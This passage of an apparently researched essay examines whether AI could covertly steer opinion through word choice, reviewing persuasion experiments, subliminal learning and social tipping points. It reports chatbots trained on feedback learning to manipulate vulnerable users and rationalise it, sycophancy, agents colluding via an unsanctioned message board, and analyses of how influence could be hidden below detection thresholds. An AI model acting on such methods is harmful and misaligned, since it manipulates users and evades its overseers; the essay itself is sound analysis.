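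The researchers also limited the AI's speed and message length to match the debaters'. Without limits, it wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about a minute and a half. With the limits, the AI did exactly as well as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of under two points either way. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. Their sense of being understood also declined, but only about half as much.

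Most of the AI's lead seems to come from how many claims it makes. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims closely predicted persuasiveness, and once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for it, the difference between humans and AI was no longer significant. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well than the total number. Participants' impressions of whether the other side had made things up were almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false.

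The experiment restricted speed and length together, so their effects can't be separated, and it did not randomly assign the number of claims. People may also be impressed that the AI can write a long answer instantly. The setting favored the AI too, because human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply, and canvassers presumably do most of their work by talking.

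Results can differ when an AI debates a person before judges. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered a Llama model in 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters. Five judges rated each debate. The model won 51.2 percent of their verdicts and had the sixth-highest average score of the 21 debaters. The model was older, and the judges were picking a winner rather than discussing their own opinions. But they also heard someone answer the model's points, which participants in the persuasion experiments did not.

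### From opinions to donations

The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues offered people a £1 bonus and the chance to give some of it to Save the Children. Some people first talked with a professional canvasser from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They gave 6.6 pence more on average than a control group. Those who talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, an increase more than three times as large. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the AI clearly had the larger effect.

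Giving away part of a £1 windfall is a much smaller step than changing a vote or joining a strike. Getting people to donate also seems to require a different approach from changing their opinions. In the donation experiment, the AI had instructions to explain what a gift would achieve. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, tested chatbots that asked people to sign petitions. It reports that a chatbot's effect on support for a petition did not predict its effect on signing. Facts about the issue mainly changed attitudes, while a mixture of strategies worked best for getting signatures. To get people to act, as the strong form of the steering hypothesis requires, an AI could therefore not rely on changing their opinions.

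### How long the effects last

Participants in the 2025 experiments kept between 36 and 42 percent of the original shift a month after their conversation with GPT-4o. In the American voter experiment, about a third remained after a month. *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a University of Waterloo thesis, found some overall change after eighteen weeks, though by the seventh week only arguments told as stories still had an effect.

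The contest with the experts had the longest follow-up. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later. Those who had talked with the AI or a canvasser were not detectably more generous with it than the control group.

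Even a small lasting effect can matter in a large population, but the total depends on how many people have the conversations. If one adult in ten had a single conversation like these, and the effect faded at the same rate, average opinion in the country would be about 0.2 points different ten months later. Repetition might increase the effect. If someone had such a conversation every month, each added 13 points, and 40 percent of the total remained the next month, that person's shift would level off at about 22 points. This estimate is probably too high, because the second conversation would offer fewer new facts than the first. No experiment has yet measured the effect of such repetition.

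### Why a better system might go further

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it reached general intelligence (Krywko, 2025, *Researchers find what makes AI chatbots politically persuasive*). If superhuman means better than debating champions at changing opinions in a text chat, he was right. The steering hypothesis often assumes a system that can do much more and talk almost anyone into almost anything. In the experiments, just over half of the people who opposed a policy still did not support it after chatting with the AI.

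People who expect a superintelligence to be more persuasive usually argue that it would understand each person far better. Campaigns have long tailored messages to particular groups, and *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* argues that the labour of profiling people and writing for each of them limited this. Language models greatly reduce that labour, but the benefit has so far been disappointing. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no significant advantage for messages that GPT-4 had tailored to individuals. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, did not find tailored messages clearly better than a generic one either. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the research as conflicting, since one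 study did find that matching messages to a person's psychological profile made them significantly more persuasive.

These experiments typically gave the models only a few demographic facts about each person and perhaps a paragraph of their opinions. An assistant that had read someone's email for three years would have information about whom they admire, what they are ashamed of and which arguments they have already rejected. It is unknown whether that would make the assistant much more persuasive or add only another half a point, and this may be the most important gap in the evidence about a ceiling.

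A long relationship could matter for trust as well as for knowledge. All the persuaders in the contest with experts were strangers to the people they talked with. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, gave 360 participants a shared history with an assistant and had them ask it for a letter cancelling an arrangement. In one condition, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the arrangement, in keeping with the earlier conversations. Three quarters of the participants sent the letter. Eleven of them still said at the end that they wanted to cancel. The history was created for the experiment rather than built up over years of real use, so the result only hints that an assistant may sometimes change what people do without persuading them.

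People who expect very powerful persuasion also cite the AI-box role-plays. In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played an AI locked in a computer and tried to persuade another person to let it out, in a text chat of at least two hours. His first two opponents had both been sure they would refuse, but both gave in. He later played three games for higher stakes and won one. The transcripts are secret, the players were volunteers, nothing real would have escaped if they lost, and a human played the AI. The games are a reason not to be too confident in one's own resistance, but they provide almost no evidence about what a machine could do.

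### What holds persuasion back

The measured gains diminish with more computation or more claims. At 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computation, each extra point requires about four times as much as the last. Going from 12 claims per conversation to 37 added about 4 points, so if the trend continued, another 4 would take more than 100 claims. A superintelligence could write faster, but people's reading speed would still limit how much it could tell them. The unrestricted AI already wrote about 1,900 words in a typical 14-minute conversation, and a person reading at an ordinary pace needs around eight minutes to read that much.

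This limit applies to persuading people with a large number of facts. A cleverer system might persuade as well with five well-chosen facts as with forty, and new post-training methods could bring gains that the trend in model size does not predict. Still, the AI systems of late 2025 and early 2026 shifted opinions by about 13 or 14 points, while the best combinations from the year before shifted them by nearly 16. The figures are not strictly comparable because the issues and control groups were different, but they give no sign that persuasiveness is rising as steeply as models' other abilities.

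In real campaigns, political persuasion usually achieves very little. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as phone calls, visits and post, and their best estimate of its effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. The exceptions were mostly campaigns that reached voters long before election day, and those effects faded. Vargiu and Nai, citing the same work, put the realistic effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point. That figure is a share of votes, while the 2 to 3 points that chatbots achieved in the American experiment are on a rating scale, so the two can't be compared directly. However, Lin and colleagues' effects were larger than those typical of video adverts.

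One reason persuasion can be weaker in the field is that voters are already hearing from the other side. Another is that people in the experiments were paid to take part, and few would otherwise spend a quarter of an hour discussing rail fares with an AI. Apart from a covert experiment on Reddit, there is little evidence of how well AI persuades people who never agreed to take part in a study. But conversation can work in the field, as Broockman and Kalla reported in 2016, when they found that a doorstep conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

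The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier offers a more general reason for doubt in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), arguing that people are much less gullible than is commonly thought. They compare what they hear with what they already believe, ask whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and want better reasons for a claim when being wrong would hurt them more. Mass propaganda therefore works mainly when it tells people what they were already inclined to think. Nazi radio, for instance, seems to have increased antisemitism mostly in places that had a history of it.

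Some of the evidence on chatbots fits this account well. People changed their minds when they were given reasons, and American voters moved less on two famous candidates than on a ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. People also become warier when they have cause to. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot persuades less when people believe it is politically biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that short warnings reduced the effect of chatbots by about 48 percent in two experiments with 3,208 participants. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr achieved a similar reduction by showing people a chatbot's secret instructions, whereas the warnings on autocomplete had no effect.

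But vigilance depends on being able to check claims, and nobody can check 37 of them in 14 minutes. The participants' failure to notice falsehoods suggests that people instead judge claims by how plausible they sound, and language models are good at sounding plausible. Mercier's other safeguard, judging the source, is weaker against an assistant that has already earned its user's trust.

Rival persuaders may limit AI's influence more dependably than individual caution does. If each side in a dispute has an equally good chatbot, neither gains much of an advantage. This assumes that developers let their chatbots argue for any side. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone has equal access to the models, a developer could tilt the contest by deciding which positions its models will defend.

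### What the results imply for steering by vocabulary

When the AI could write only about 50 words at a time, it had no advantage over the coached debaters, even though its longer conversations gave it more words in total, about 350 against 280. If language models had found unusually potent words, the AI should have kept some advantage under that limit. It did not rely on emphatic language either. It used fewer words such as "absolutely" than its human opponents, and adjusting for expressions of certainty and doubt did not reduce its lead. In the 2025 experiments, moral reframing, the strategy closest to framing an issue differently, was less effective than having no strategy.

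Persuading people with a large number of claims is also a poor way to steer them secretly. The system has to make dozens of claims openly about the subject on which it is trying to change someone's mind, and that person can save the conversation and show it to a journalist. A biased selection of facts would be harder to spot than a false claim, but readers could still tell from the text which side the system favored.

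However, these studies did not test the effect of loaded words. The AI that competed with experts was instructed to win with information, so it is unsurprising that information explains most of its success. Nobody trained a model to promote a policy through vocabulary alone, or followed people who heard the same slanted term for a year.

The 2025 experiments in which a second model chose the replies come closest to an open search for whatever persuades people, because that model could favour a reply for any reason, including its wording. With the Llama models, the chosen replies added about one checkable claim per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, this would explain only a small part of the 2.3-point gain. The rest may have come from better arguments, tone or wording, but the experiments do not separate these.

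## How a system could find wordings that work and use them consistently

To steer people through its choice of words, a system would need feedback, the fifth condition in the chain, to identify which words have the intended effect. Then it would have to keep using those words in millions of separate conversations, perhaps for years, while its developers replaced it with newer versions.

### Choosing every synonym for its effect

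A comment on an internet forum describes the purest form of the idea, as a science-fiction plot. An AI has a very accurate model of its reader. For each word that has a synonym, it predicts how likely the reader is to take a certain action after reading each version. It keeps the word that makes the action more likely before moving on to the next.

The author did not expect this to work, because so many other things affect what a person does that nobody could predict the effect of such tiny changes. Even if somebody could, the effect of a whole text is unlikely to be the sum of the effects of its words.

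That second objection greatly affects how much the system has to learn. Suppose a reply contains 40 words with one usable synonym each. If the effects of the words add up, the system has 40 numbers to learn. If pairs of words also affect each other, it has another 780 to learn. If every word's effect depends on all the others, there are 2<sup>40</sup> versions of the reply, or about a trillion, and each could have a different effect. Words do interact. For example, "relocation" may sound kind next to "support" and sinister next to "deadline".

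A superintelligence would presumably understand language well enough to dismiss almost all of these versions without trying them, as any good writer does. But it would then be relying on its own judgement about very small effects, and it could check that judgement only by observing real readers.

### Many pushes below the threshold

An online essay uses the term "sum-threshold attack" for any attempt to have a large effect by adding up many small pushes, each below the threshold at which people would notice it. In one of the essay's examples, Bob looks faintly annoyed whenever Alice mentions plums. She gradually stops mentioning them around him and may never realise why. If she complained, she would have little evidence, because each look could have meant something else. Someone who suspected an assistant of favouring landlords would have the same difficulty, because no single use of "relocation"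 would prove it.

The essay also gives the example of a messenger who carries a list of 100 numbers, each with a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and wants to increase their total by 100. Adding 100 to one number would be obvious, but if the messenger added 1 to each, every number would still look plausible.

However, this works only if the recipient checks the numbers one by one. Random errors partly cancel out, so the total has a standard deviation of only 10. An increase of 100 is ten times that, and a recipient who knew roughly what the total should be would notice it at once. To hide from such a recipient, the messenger could add only perhaps 10 or 20 to the total. The amount that can be hidden grows with the square root of the length of the list, so a list a hundred times as long would hide only ten times as much influence. A system that spreads its influence over a billion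 conversations can therefore hide it much more easily from each user than from someone who can analyze the conversations together, as linguists do when they look for word shifts in large collections of text.

### How many people it takes to find a small effect

The system has a statistical problem of its own, because an effect too small for people to notice is also hard for the system to measure. The obvious method is an experiment in which one group of users reads "eviction", another reads "relocation", and the system compares their opinions afterwards. Researchers often express the difference as *d*, the number of standard deviations between the two averages. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about this many people:

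*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of success. Because *d* is squared, an effect one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many people to find. The last column below assumes that opinions follow a bell curve and that the population starts out evenly split.

| Effect (*d*) | People needed per group | An even split becomes |
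|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | About 390 | 57.9 to 42.1 |
| 0.02 | About 39,000 | 50.8 to 49.2 |
| 0.002 | About 3.9 million | 50.08 to 49.92 |

The biased autocomplete in the 2023 experiment had an effect of around 0.2. Changing one word would presumably do much less, so 0.02 is a generous guess. Detecting an effect that small would take 78,000 people, more than most academic experiments could recruit, but an assistant with a billion users could easily find them. The effect could also be useful, because if it were real and carried over into behaviour, it would change the answers of 400,000 people in a country of 50 million voters.

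The system could test many words on the same people by choosing each synonym at random, independently of the others. But if it tried 10,000 swaps and none had any effect, about 250 would still seem to work in the desired direction by chance. Repeating the tests on new people would reduce these to about six. So for an assistant of this size, the number of users is not the main obstacle if the system can observe the outcome and the effects add up.

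### What breaks the sum

An assistant usually can't observe the outcome. It has access to what the user types next, but not to how they vote or what they say at a tenants' meeting. If it could collect opinions from only one user in a hundred, it would need 3.9 million people per group to get 39,000 results. Users who volunteer their opinions may also differ from those who don't. Yes-or-no answers contain less information than ratings, so using them would raise the requirement from 39,000 answers to about 62,000. Agents that read a user's email and calendar could observe much more, though probably not how the user votes in a secret ballot.

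Delay makes it even harder to learn which wordings work. By the time of an election eight months later, a user may have had hundreds of other conversations, and the system would have to work out which ones affected their vote. It could ask users for their opinions right after a conversation, as researchers do, but that would reward wordings whose effects soon fade, as most of the AI's effect did in the contest with expert persuaders. If the system waited six months for each result, it could complete only two rounds of learning a year.

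Conditions would also change between rounds. "Relocation" might work well until newspapers exposed a scandal in a relocation programme, after which the system's earlier data would mislead it. A successful experiment would itself change conditions, because users who had picked up the new word would repeat it to people in the comparison group. The measured difference between the groups would then shrink even though the word was working.

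A system could avoid some of the trouble with interactions by scoring whole replies instead of single words, as the second model did in the 2025 persuasion experiments. That model had learnt from people who rated their opinions immediately after the conversation, which ordinary chatbot users rarely do. Simulated readers would instantly provide as many ratings as the system needed. But the system would still need 39,000 real people in each group to confirm a simulated effect of 0.02 standard deviations.

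These obstacles are much smaller for large effects that show up quickly. A system trying to sell someone a book or get a high rating for an answer can learn the result within minutes. That makes sales and approval far easier to optimise than opinion on housing policy, and companies already collect this feedback.

### Manipulation that nobody planned

Training on people's reactions can produce manipulation even if no developer wants it. For example, a program that recommends articles might be scored on how well it predicts what users will click. It can raise its score by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a program will change its users in this way. They call an incentive "hidden" if the program doesn't act on it, usually because its training never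 connects its actions with their later effects on users.

They tested this with a simple task. A program has to guess two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other varies less in the next round, so a worse guess now makes the later task easier. Programs trained in the ordinary way did not learn to do this. The researchers then trained several copies of the program at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. These programs often did learn it, even though they were scored the same way as before. In a simulated news service, the same selection method made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further.

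Krueger and colleagues built the possibility of changing users into the simulation, so it doesn't show how easily real readers change. But the selection step resembles something companies already do. A developer who tries several versions of a chatbot and keeps the one users like best may be selecting for influence over users without knowing it. The researchers tried to prevent the problem by moving programs between environments so that none benefited from its own earlier influence. That worked in the simple tasks but not in the news service.

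How far ahead a system plans can also affect how much it changes people's tastes. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes could change with what they were shown. Some tastes made users' choices more predictable, which made those users easier to keep engaged. A recommender that maximised long-term engagement drove almost all users to the same tastes. One that considered only the next choice did this less strongly.

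The long-term recommender scored 7.49 for engagement and the short-sighted one 5.71. When Carroll and colleagues valued the same items by the tastes users had started with, the long-term recommender scored −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99. The long-term recommender's users were therefore highly engaged with things that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. Penalising the recommender for shifting tastes prevented most of this but reduced engagement somewhat. The researchers chose a setting in which changing users would increase engagement, and they warn that real people's preferences are more complicated.

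*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest experiment on chatbots. The researchers repeatedly trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, users described a harmful habit to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Most rated sensible advice highly, but 2 percent were gullible or dependent and preferred encouragement. The model learnt to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their drug use or violence, while continuing to give everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even when the descriptions did not say outright that a user was gullible.

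This model scored the same on standard tests for flattery and toxic language as it had before training, because it behaved badly only with a few people. Williams and colleagues also tried using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In a scenario where the ticket-booking tool was broken, this stopped the chatbot from claiming to have made the booking, but it learnt instead to talk customers out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, so a developer checking that reasoning would rarely have found a plan to manipulate people. Written reasoning also may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

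No real users took part, and training that took up to ten future steps into account was too unstable to increase the harmful behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn from ratings to treat a few people differently, but not that it can learn from them to change someone's opinions slowly over many months.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ratings from real users contributed to a similar failure on a much larger scale. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new, sycophantic version of its GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks that together these changes weakened the main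 reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. The combined model then did well in automated tests, and the few users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company released the model because the other results were favourable. By Sunday 27 April, the company had seen enough problems to change the model's hidden instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

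The episode is good evidence that individually harmless changes can be harmful together, and that a company can miss this even when it controls the model. But there was no sign of a hidden goal. The company noticed the problem within days because the flattery was so obvious, and a shift one tenth as large might have lasted much longer.

Sycophancy is also a poor way to move a population in one direction. In an experiment on political questions by Williams and colleagues, the model learnt to agree strongly with whatever the user already believed, however extreme. If many people used such an assistant, each would become more confident in their existing opinions. To move them towards the same opinion, the training would have to reward that opinion, or some users' beliefs would have to lead to more reward than others', as certain tastes did in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues.

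### Shared habits and shared plans

Once a system has found a wording that works, it can easily use that wording everywhere. A chatbot runs as many copies of one model, all with the same weights (the numbers set by training). Given the same text, the copies compute the same probabilities for the next word, so they don't need to exchange messages to be consistent. If the probability of "relocation" is 9 percent wherever it or an alternative would fit, then across a million such places its share will typically be within about 0.03 percentage points of 9 percent.

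The match is less exact in real use because the text before the word differs. Chatbots tend to repeat their users' nouns, so someone who asks about an "eviction" will probably get an answer that uses that word. A chatbot's own choice of word should therefore have the most influence on people who have not yet settled on one.

Changing wording according to a plan is much harder than using the same wording out of habit. Suppose a system wanted to call evictions "relocations" for two years and then, once the word was familiar, start describing people who opposed relocations as obstructive. A copy answering a question about rent would have to know that the plan existed and which stage it had reached. It could look this up in a shared record, but anyone who found the record would have evidence of the plan. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*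 (2026) describes OpenAI agents that did use a shared record, coordinating an attack on another company through an unsanctioned message board. Alternatively, each copy could work out the stage from the date and the way people were writing. Copies of the same model might often reach the same conclusion from the same facts, though each would see a different user and different instructions.

The plan would also need an aim that survived model updates. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each with new post-training. The preference for "delve", which nobody was trying to protect or conceal, became much weaker from one OpenAI model to the next. In a ten-year campaign, the aim would have to survive dozens of such changes, unless someone outside the model kept restoring it. Such a campaign is easier to imagine from a company or government than from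 an AI acting on its own, because people can write the plan down and train each new model to follow it.

### Preferences that pass from model to model

Developers often train new models on text written by older ones, which might pass on a preference even if the text never mentions it. Researchers call this "subliminal learning". *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard everything except the numbers and train a "student", a copy of the original model, on them. In some cases, the student then names the cat as its favourite animal much more often than before. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, found it in several OpenAI models.

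Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They mostly used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The effect was strongest for medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the text at the start of the conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers when the opening instructions matched those used in training, but in only 12.9 percent when there were none, compared with 8.9 percent for the original model.

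In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) disagree that the effect depends on LoRA, since they also produced it by training all the weights of a small model. They then tested whether teacher and student have to be related. For each pairing, they counted the students that preferred the chosen animal more strongly than any student in a control group did. When teacher and student started as the same Pythia model, 97 percent of students passed this test, and their median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points. When one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model, which has a different architecture, 14 percent passed, with a median increase of 2.5 points.

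Part of Tang and colleagues' explanation resembles the hypothesis about word choice. They replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that occurred as often as in the originals but in no meaningful order. These still transmitted between 40 and 92 percent of the preference in the Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in the OLMo models. So a slight difference in how often certain numbers occur can pass on a preference for elephants, at least between small, closely related models.

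The students learned by adjusting their weights to match the teacher's output, which people don't do when they read, so these experiments don't support the idea that number or word frequencies could secretly implant an opinion in a human reader. They do suggest that a developer's new model might inherit an earlier model's preference without the developer noticing. But a favourite animal can be named in one word, and neither paper tested whether a plan with several stages could be passed on in the same way.

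### Several assistants with different habits

A system with competitors would have less control over which words people read. Suppose it handles a third of all chatbot conversations and raises "relocation" from 7 percent to 9, while its rivals stay at 7. The word's share across all chatbots rises only to about 7.7 percent. Rivals may also favor a different word, as they do with marker words, so someone who used two assistants might read "relocation" in one and "eviction" in the other. That would probably weaken the framing, and it would make the system's experiments harder to interpret, since it would have no record of what its users had read elsewhere.

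Rival models can still come to resemble each other, because they learn from much of the same text, which increasingly includes other chatbots' answers, and their developers reward answers that similar raters prefer. Subliminal learning might also contribute, although the results for unrelated models suggest that its effect would be small. Favoring the same words would not give the models a shared goal, so the strong form of the hypothesis is easiest to imagine if one system dominates. Counting brands can overstate the number of separate models in use, because many apps with different names send their users' questions to the same few models.

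## How new words and beliefs spread from person to person

An assistant can show a word to a billion users, but the word might still not become part of the language. If people use the word only in text the assistant drafted or while chatting with the assistant, it will vanish when the company changes the model. The sixth condition in the chain is that people pass the change on to one another when no AI is involved, because otherwise it won't last.

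How far a word spreads depends on how many others each person passes it on to before they stop using it. Call the average *R*. If *R* is 0.5, every hundred people who learn the word from the assistant will eventually lead to another hundred learning it from other people. If *R* is 0.9, they will lead to 900 more. In both cases, the word dies out once the assistant stops supplying new users. It keeps spreading by itself only if *R* is above 1. Nobody has measured *R* for "delve" or any other marker word, because the studies of talks and podcasts counted how often people said these words without tracing where they had picked them up.

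### The tipping point near 25 percent

A new word usually has to displace one that people already use. Social scientists have long suspected that a large enough committed minority, a group that keeps using one convention whatever others do, can overturn an established one. In some theoretical models, the minority must be 10 percent of the population, while observers of gender conventions in company leadership suggested 30 or even 40 percent. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea with a naming game.

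The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, software paired the members of a group at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both players typed a name for it at the same time, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. They saw only their own choice and their partner's, and didn't know how large the group was. Nobody was paid for agreement across the whole group, yet every group soon settled on a single name.

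The researchers then added confederates who always gave the same new name. In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25 percent of the players, and on average only 6 percent of the ordinary players were using the new name by the final round. In the other five groups, the confederates made up between 25 and 31 percent, and at least 72 percent of the ordinary players adopted the new name. Two of the groups differed by only one confederate, and the new name took over only in the group with more.

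Centola and colleagues explain this jump with a model in which players remember roughly their last dozen rounds and choose the name most likely to match. With a memory of twelve rounds, a player switches after meeting the new name at least seven times. If 15 percent of partners use it, the chance of this in any twelve rounds is about 0.07 percent. If 25 percent do, the chance is about 1.4 percent, or twenty times as high. Each player who switches makes others slightly more likely to meet the new name. Below the tipping point, these players switch back before enough others join them, while above it their number grows until the old name falls out of use. For large groups, the model's tipping point is 24.3 percent. Longer memories raise it, though it stays well below half.

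In this model, players respond to how often they encounter the new name, regardless of who uses it. An assistant that supplied a quarter of the language someone encounters could therefore act as a committed minority by itself. But it would have to use its word every time, which would make it easier to detect. An assistant that writes "relocation" in 9 percent of the places where it would fit is far from doing that. Chatbots are also poor at sticking to their own words, since ChatGPT adopts its users' nouns much more readily than users adopt ChatGPT's.

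### Conventions among language models

AI agents increasingly write to one another, so a convention could also form among them before it reaches people. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), language models played a similar game. Each population was typically 24 copies of one model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Llama. The copies chose from ten letters, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. They could see their last five rounds but were not told that they belonged to a group. Every population settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models.

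Some letters won much more often than others, partly because models were sometimes biased towards one letter from the start. When they could choose from the whole alphabet, individual copies overwhelmingly picked "A", and so did the populations.

But groups also developed preferences that their members did not start with. In a game with only "Q" and "M", a copy of Llama 3.1 with no history chose "M" 50.8 percent of the time, statistically indistinguishable from half. By its third round, it chose "M" 56.3 percent of the time, and "M" became the convention more often than "Q". This happened because the copies reacted unevenly to failure. A copy that had tried "M" and then "Q" without a match went back to "M" 85 percent of the time, while one that had tried "Q" and then "M" went back to "Q" only 45 percent of the time. A developer who tested the copies one by one, before they had any history,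 would have found no preference. A group of AI agents could likewise come to favour a loaded word even if nobody had trained the model to prefer it.

Committed copies could overturn an established letter, but the number required varied widely with the model and the letter. A single copy was enough in one population of 48, while in another case committed copies had to make up 67 percent of the group. One model abandoned its weaker letter without any committed copies. So there is no reason to expect the 25 percent threshold to apply to AI agents, and it may not be typical of people either. Ashery and colleagues cite research suggesting that minorities as small as 0.3 percent have caused substantial linguistic and social changes, and Centola and colleagues expect the threshold to vary between settings.

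Each population in the experiment with language models contained copies of only one model, and no people took part. It is therefore unknown whether a convention that forms among AI agents would spread to the people who read their messages.

### What a naming game leaves out

In the game, the name for a stranger's face has no earlier meaning, and players lose money when their names don't match. Ordinary words already have meanings, and people usually lose no money by choosing a different synonym. Someone who says "sofa" and someone who says "couch" understand each other, so neither has much reason to switch, and the two words can coexist for generations. The tipping point in the game depends on pressure to match, which is weak for most synonyms. The pressure is stronger where only one term is accepted, such as on an official form.

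Players in the game also had equal status. Real speakers copy people they admire and avoid sounding like people they look down on, so a small group of admired speakers may spread a word more effectively than a large group of ordinary ones. Identity can also keep people from adopting a word. An American who says "estate tax" may hear "death tax" every day and still not use it, because the choice of term shows which side they are on. And the players had no stake in which name they used, whereas a tenant facing eviction has good reason to reject "relocation".

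Centola and colleagues acknowledge that emotional commitment can make people harder to sway. Giving simulated players a bias towards the established name raised the tipping point only slightly, but that result comes from a model, not from people. The experiment in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* includes more of the real-life stakes, since people's preferences gradually change and they must weigh the benefit of departing from a norm.

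Finally, in the groups Centola and colleagues studied, any member could meet any other. Most people, by contrast, talk mainly with family, friends and coworkers, who also talk with one another. A new word may therefore become common in one circle without spreading to others.

### How people take on an AI's bias

Beliefs can spread differently from names, because people can be wrong about them and may defer to a source they think is better informed. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot tracked a small error as it passed from people to an AI and then to other people. These other people judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy, and sometimes changed their answers when the AI disagreed.

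First, 50 other people did the same task without an AI, seeing each group of faces for half a second. Half of the groups were more sad than happy, but people called 53 percent of them sad. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it classified 65 percent of new groups as sad. When new participants worked alongside the program, their rate of "sad" answers rose from 50 percent beforehand to 61 percent in the last block of trials. They gave these answers before seeing the program's answers for the same faces, so the rise came from a change in their own judgement and not just from copying.

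The program exaggerated the error because its training data were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with a slant of three percentage points, it reproduced that slant. When they trained it on random answers with the same slant, it classified every group as sad. If the data contain no other useful pattern, a program does best by always giving the more common answer. Something similar may explain why models overuse marker words so heavily, even though raters chose the texts containing more of them only 52.4 percent of the time.

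People did not amplify the error in this way. In a parallel chain, a second group saw the first group's answers and then judged new faces, calling 55 percent of them sad. A third group saw the second group's answers as they worked and ended up no more biased than before. The bias disappeared in one step between people, but it was also much smaller than the program's.

Part of the program's influence came from its reputation. When the researchers told participants that its answers came from a person, the rate of "sad" answers reached only 55 percent by the last block. The rate was almost the same when they presented human answers as an AI's.

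The influence can also be beneficial. In another task, participants estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right, and those who worked with an accurate program became more accurate. A biased program influenced people just as strongly, but they believed the accurate one had influenced them more. In a test of a commercial system, participants saw pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85 percent of which showed white men. Afterwards, they were more likely to pick a white man from a set of photographs as the probable financial manager.

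These experiments are good evidence that people can absorb an AI's bias and apply it to new cases. They are weaker evidence for the "snowball effect" that Glickman and Sharot describe, because nobody trained a second program on the newly biased answers. They also did not test whether participants passed the bias on to others. The bias might have faded without the program. In the first group, the share of "sad" answers fell from 57 percent in the first block to 52 percent in the later ones, apparently because people corrected themselves with practice.

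### Is writing becoming more alike?

If millions of people take on the habits of the same few models, their writing should become more similar. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in Reddit stories, local news articles from the website Patch, and abstracts of computer science papers. They scored each text for complexity and measured how widely the scores varied within each month.

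The variation shrank after ChatGPT's release in all three collections. According to Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak*, stylistic diversity "dropped sharply", but only the news articles showed a significant immediate drop. The stories and abstracts changed gradually, and the abstracts had already been growing more alike before ChatGPT. The researchers also estimated what share of the texts AI had written. Increases in this share predicted later declines in variation among abstracts and stories, but not among news articles.

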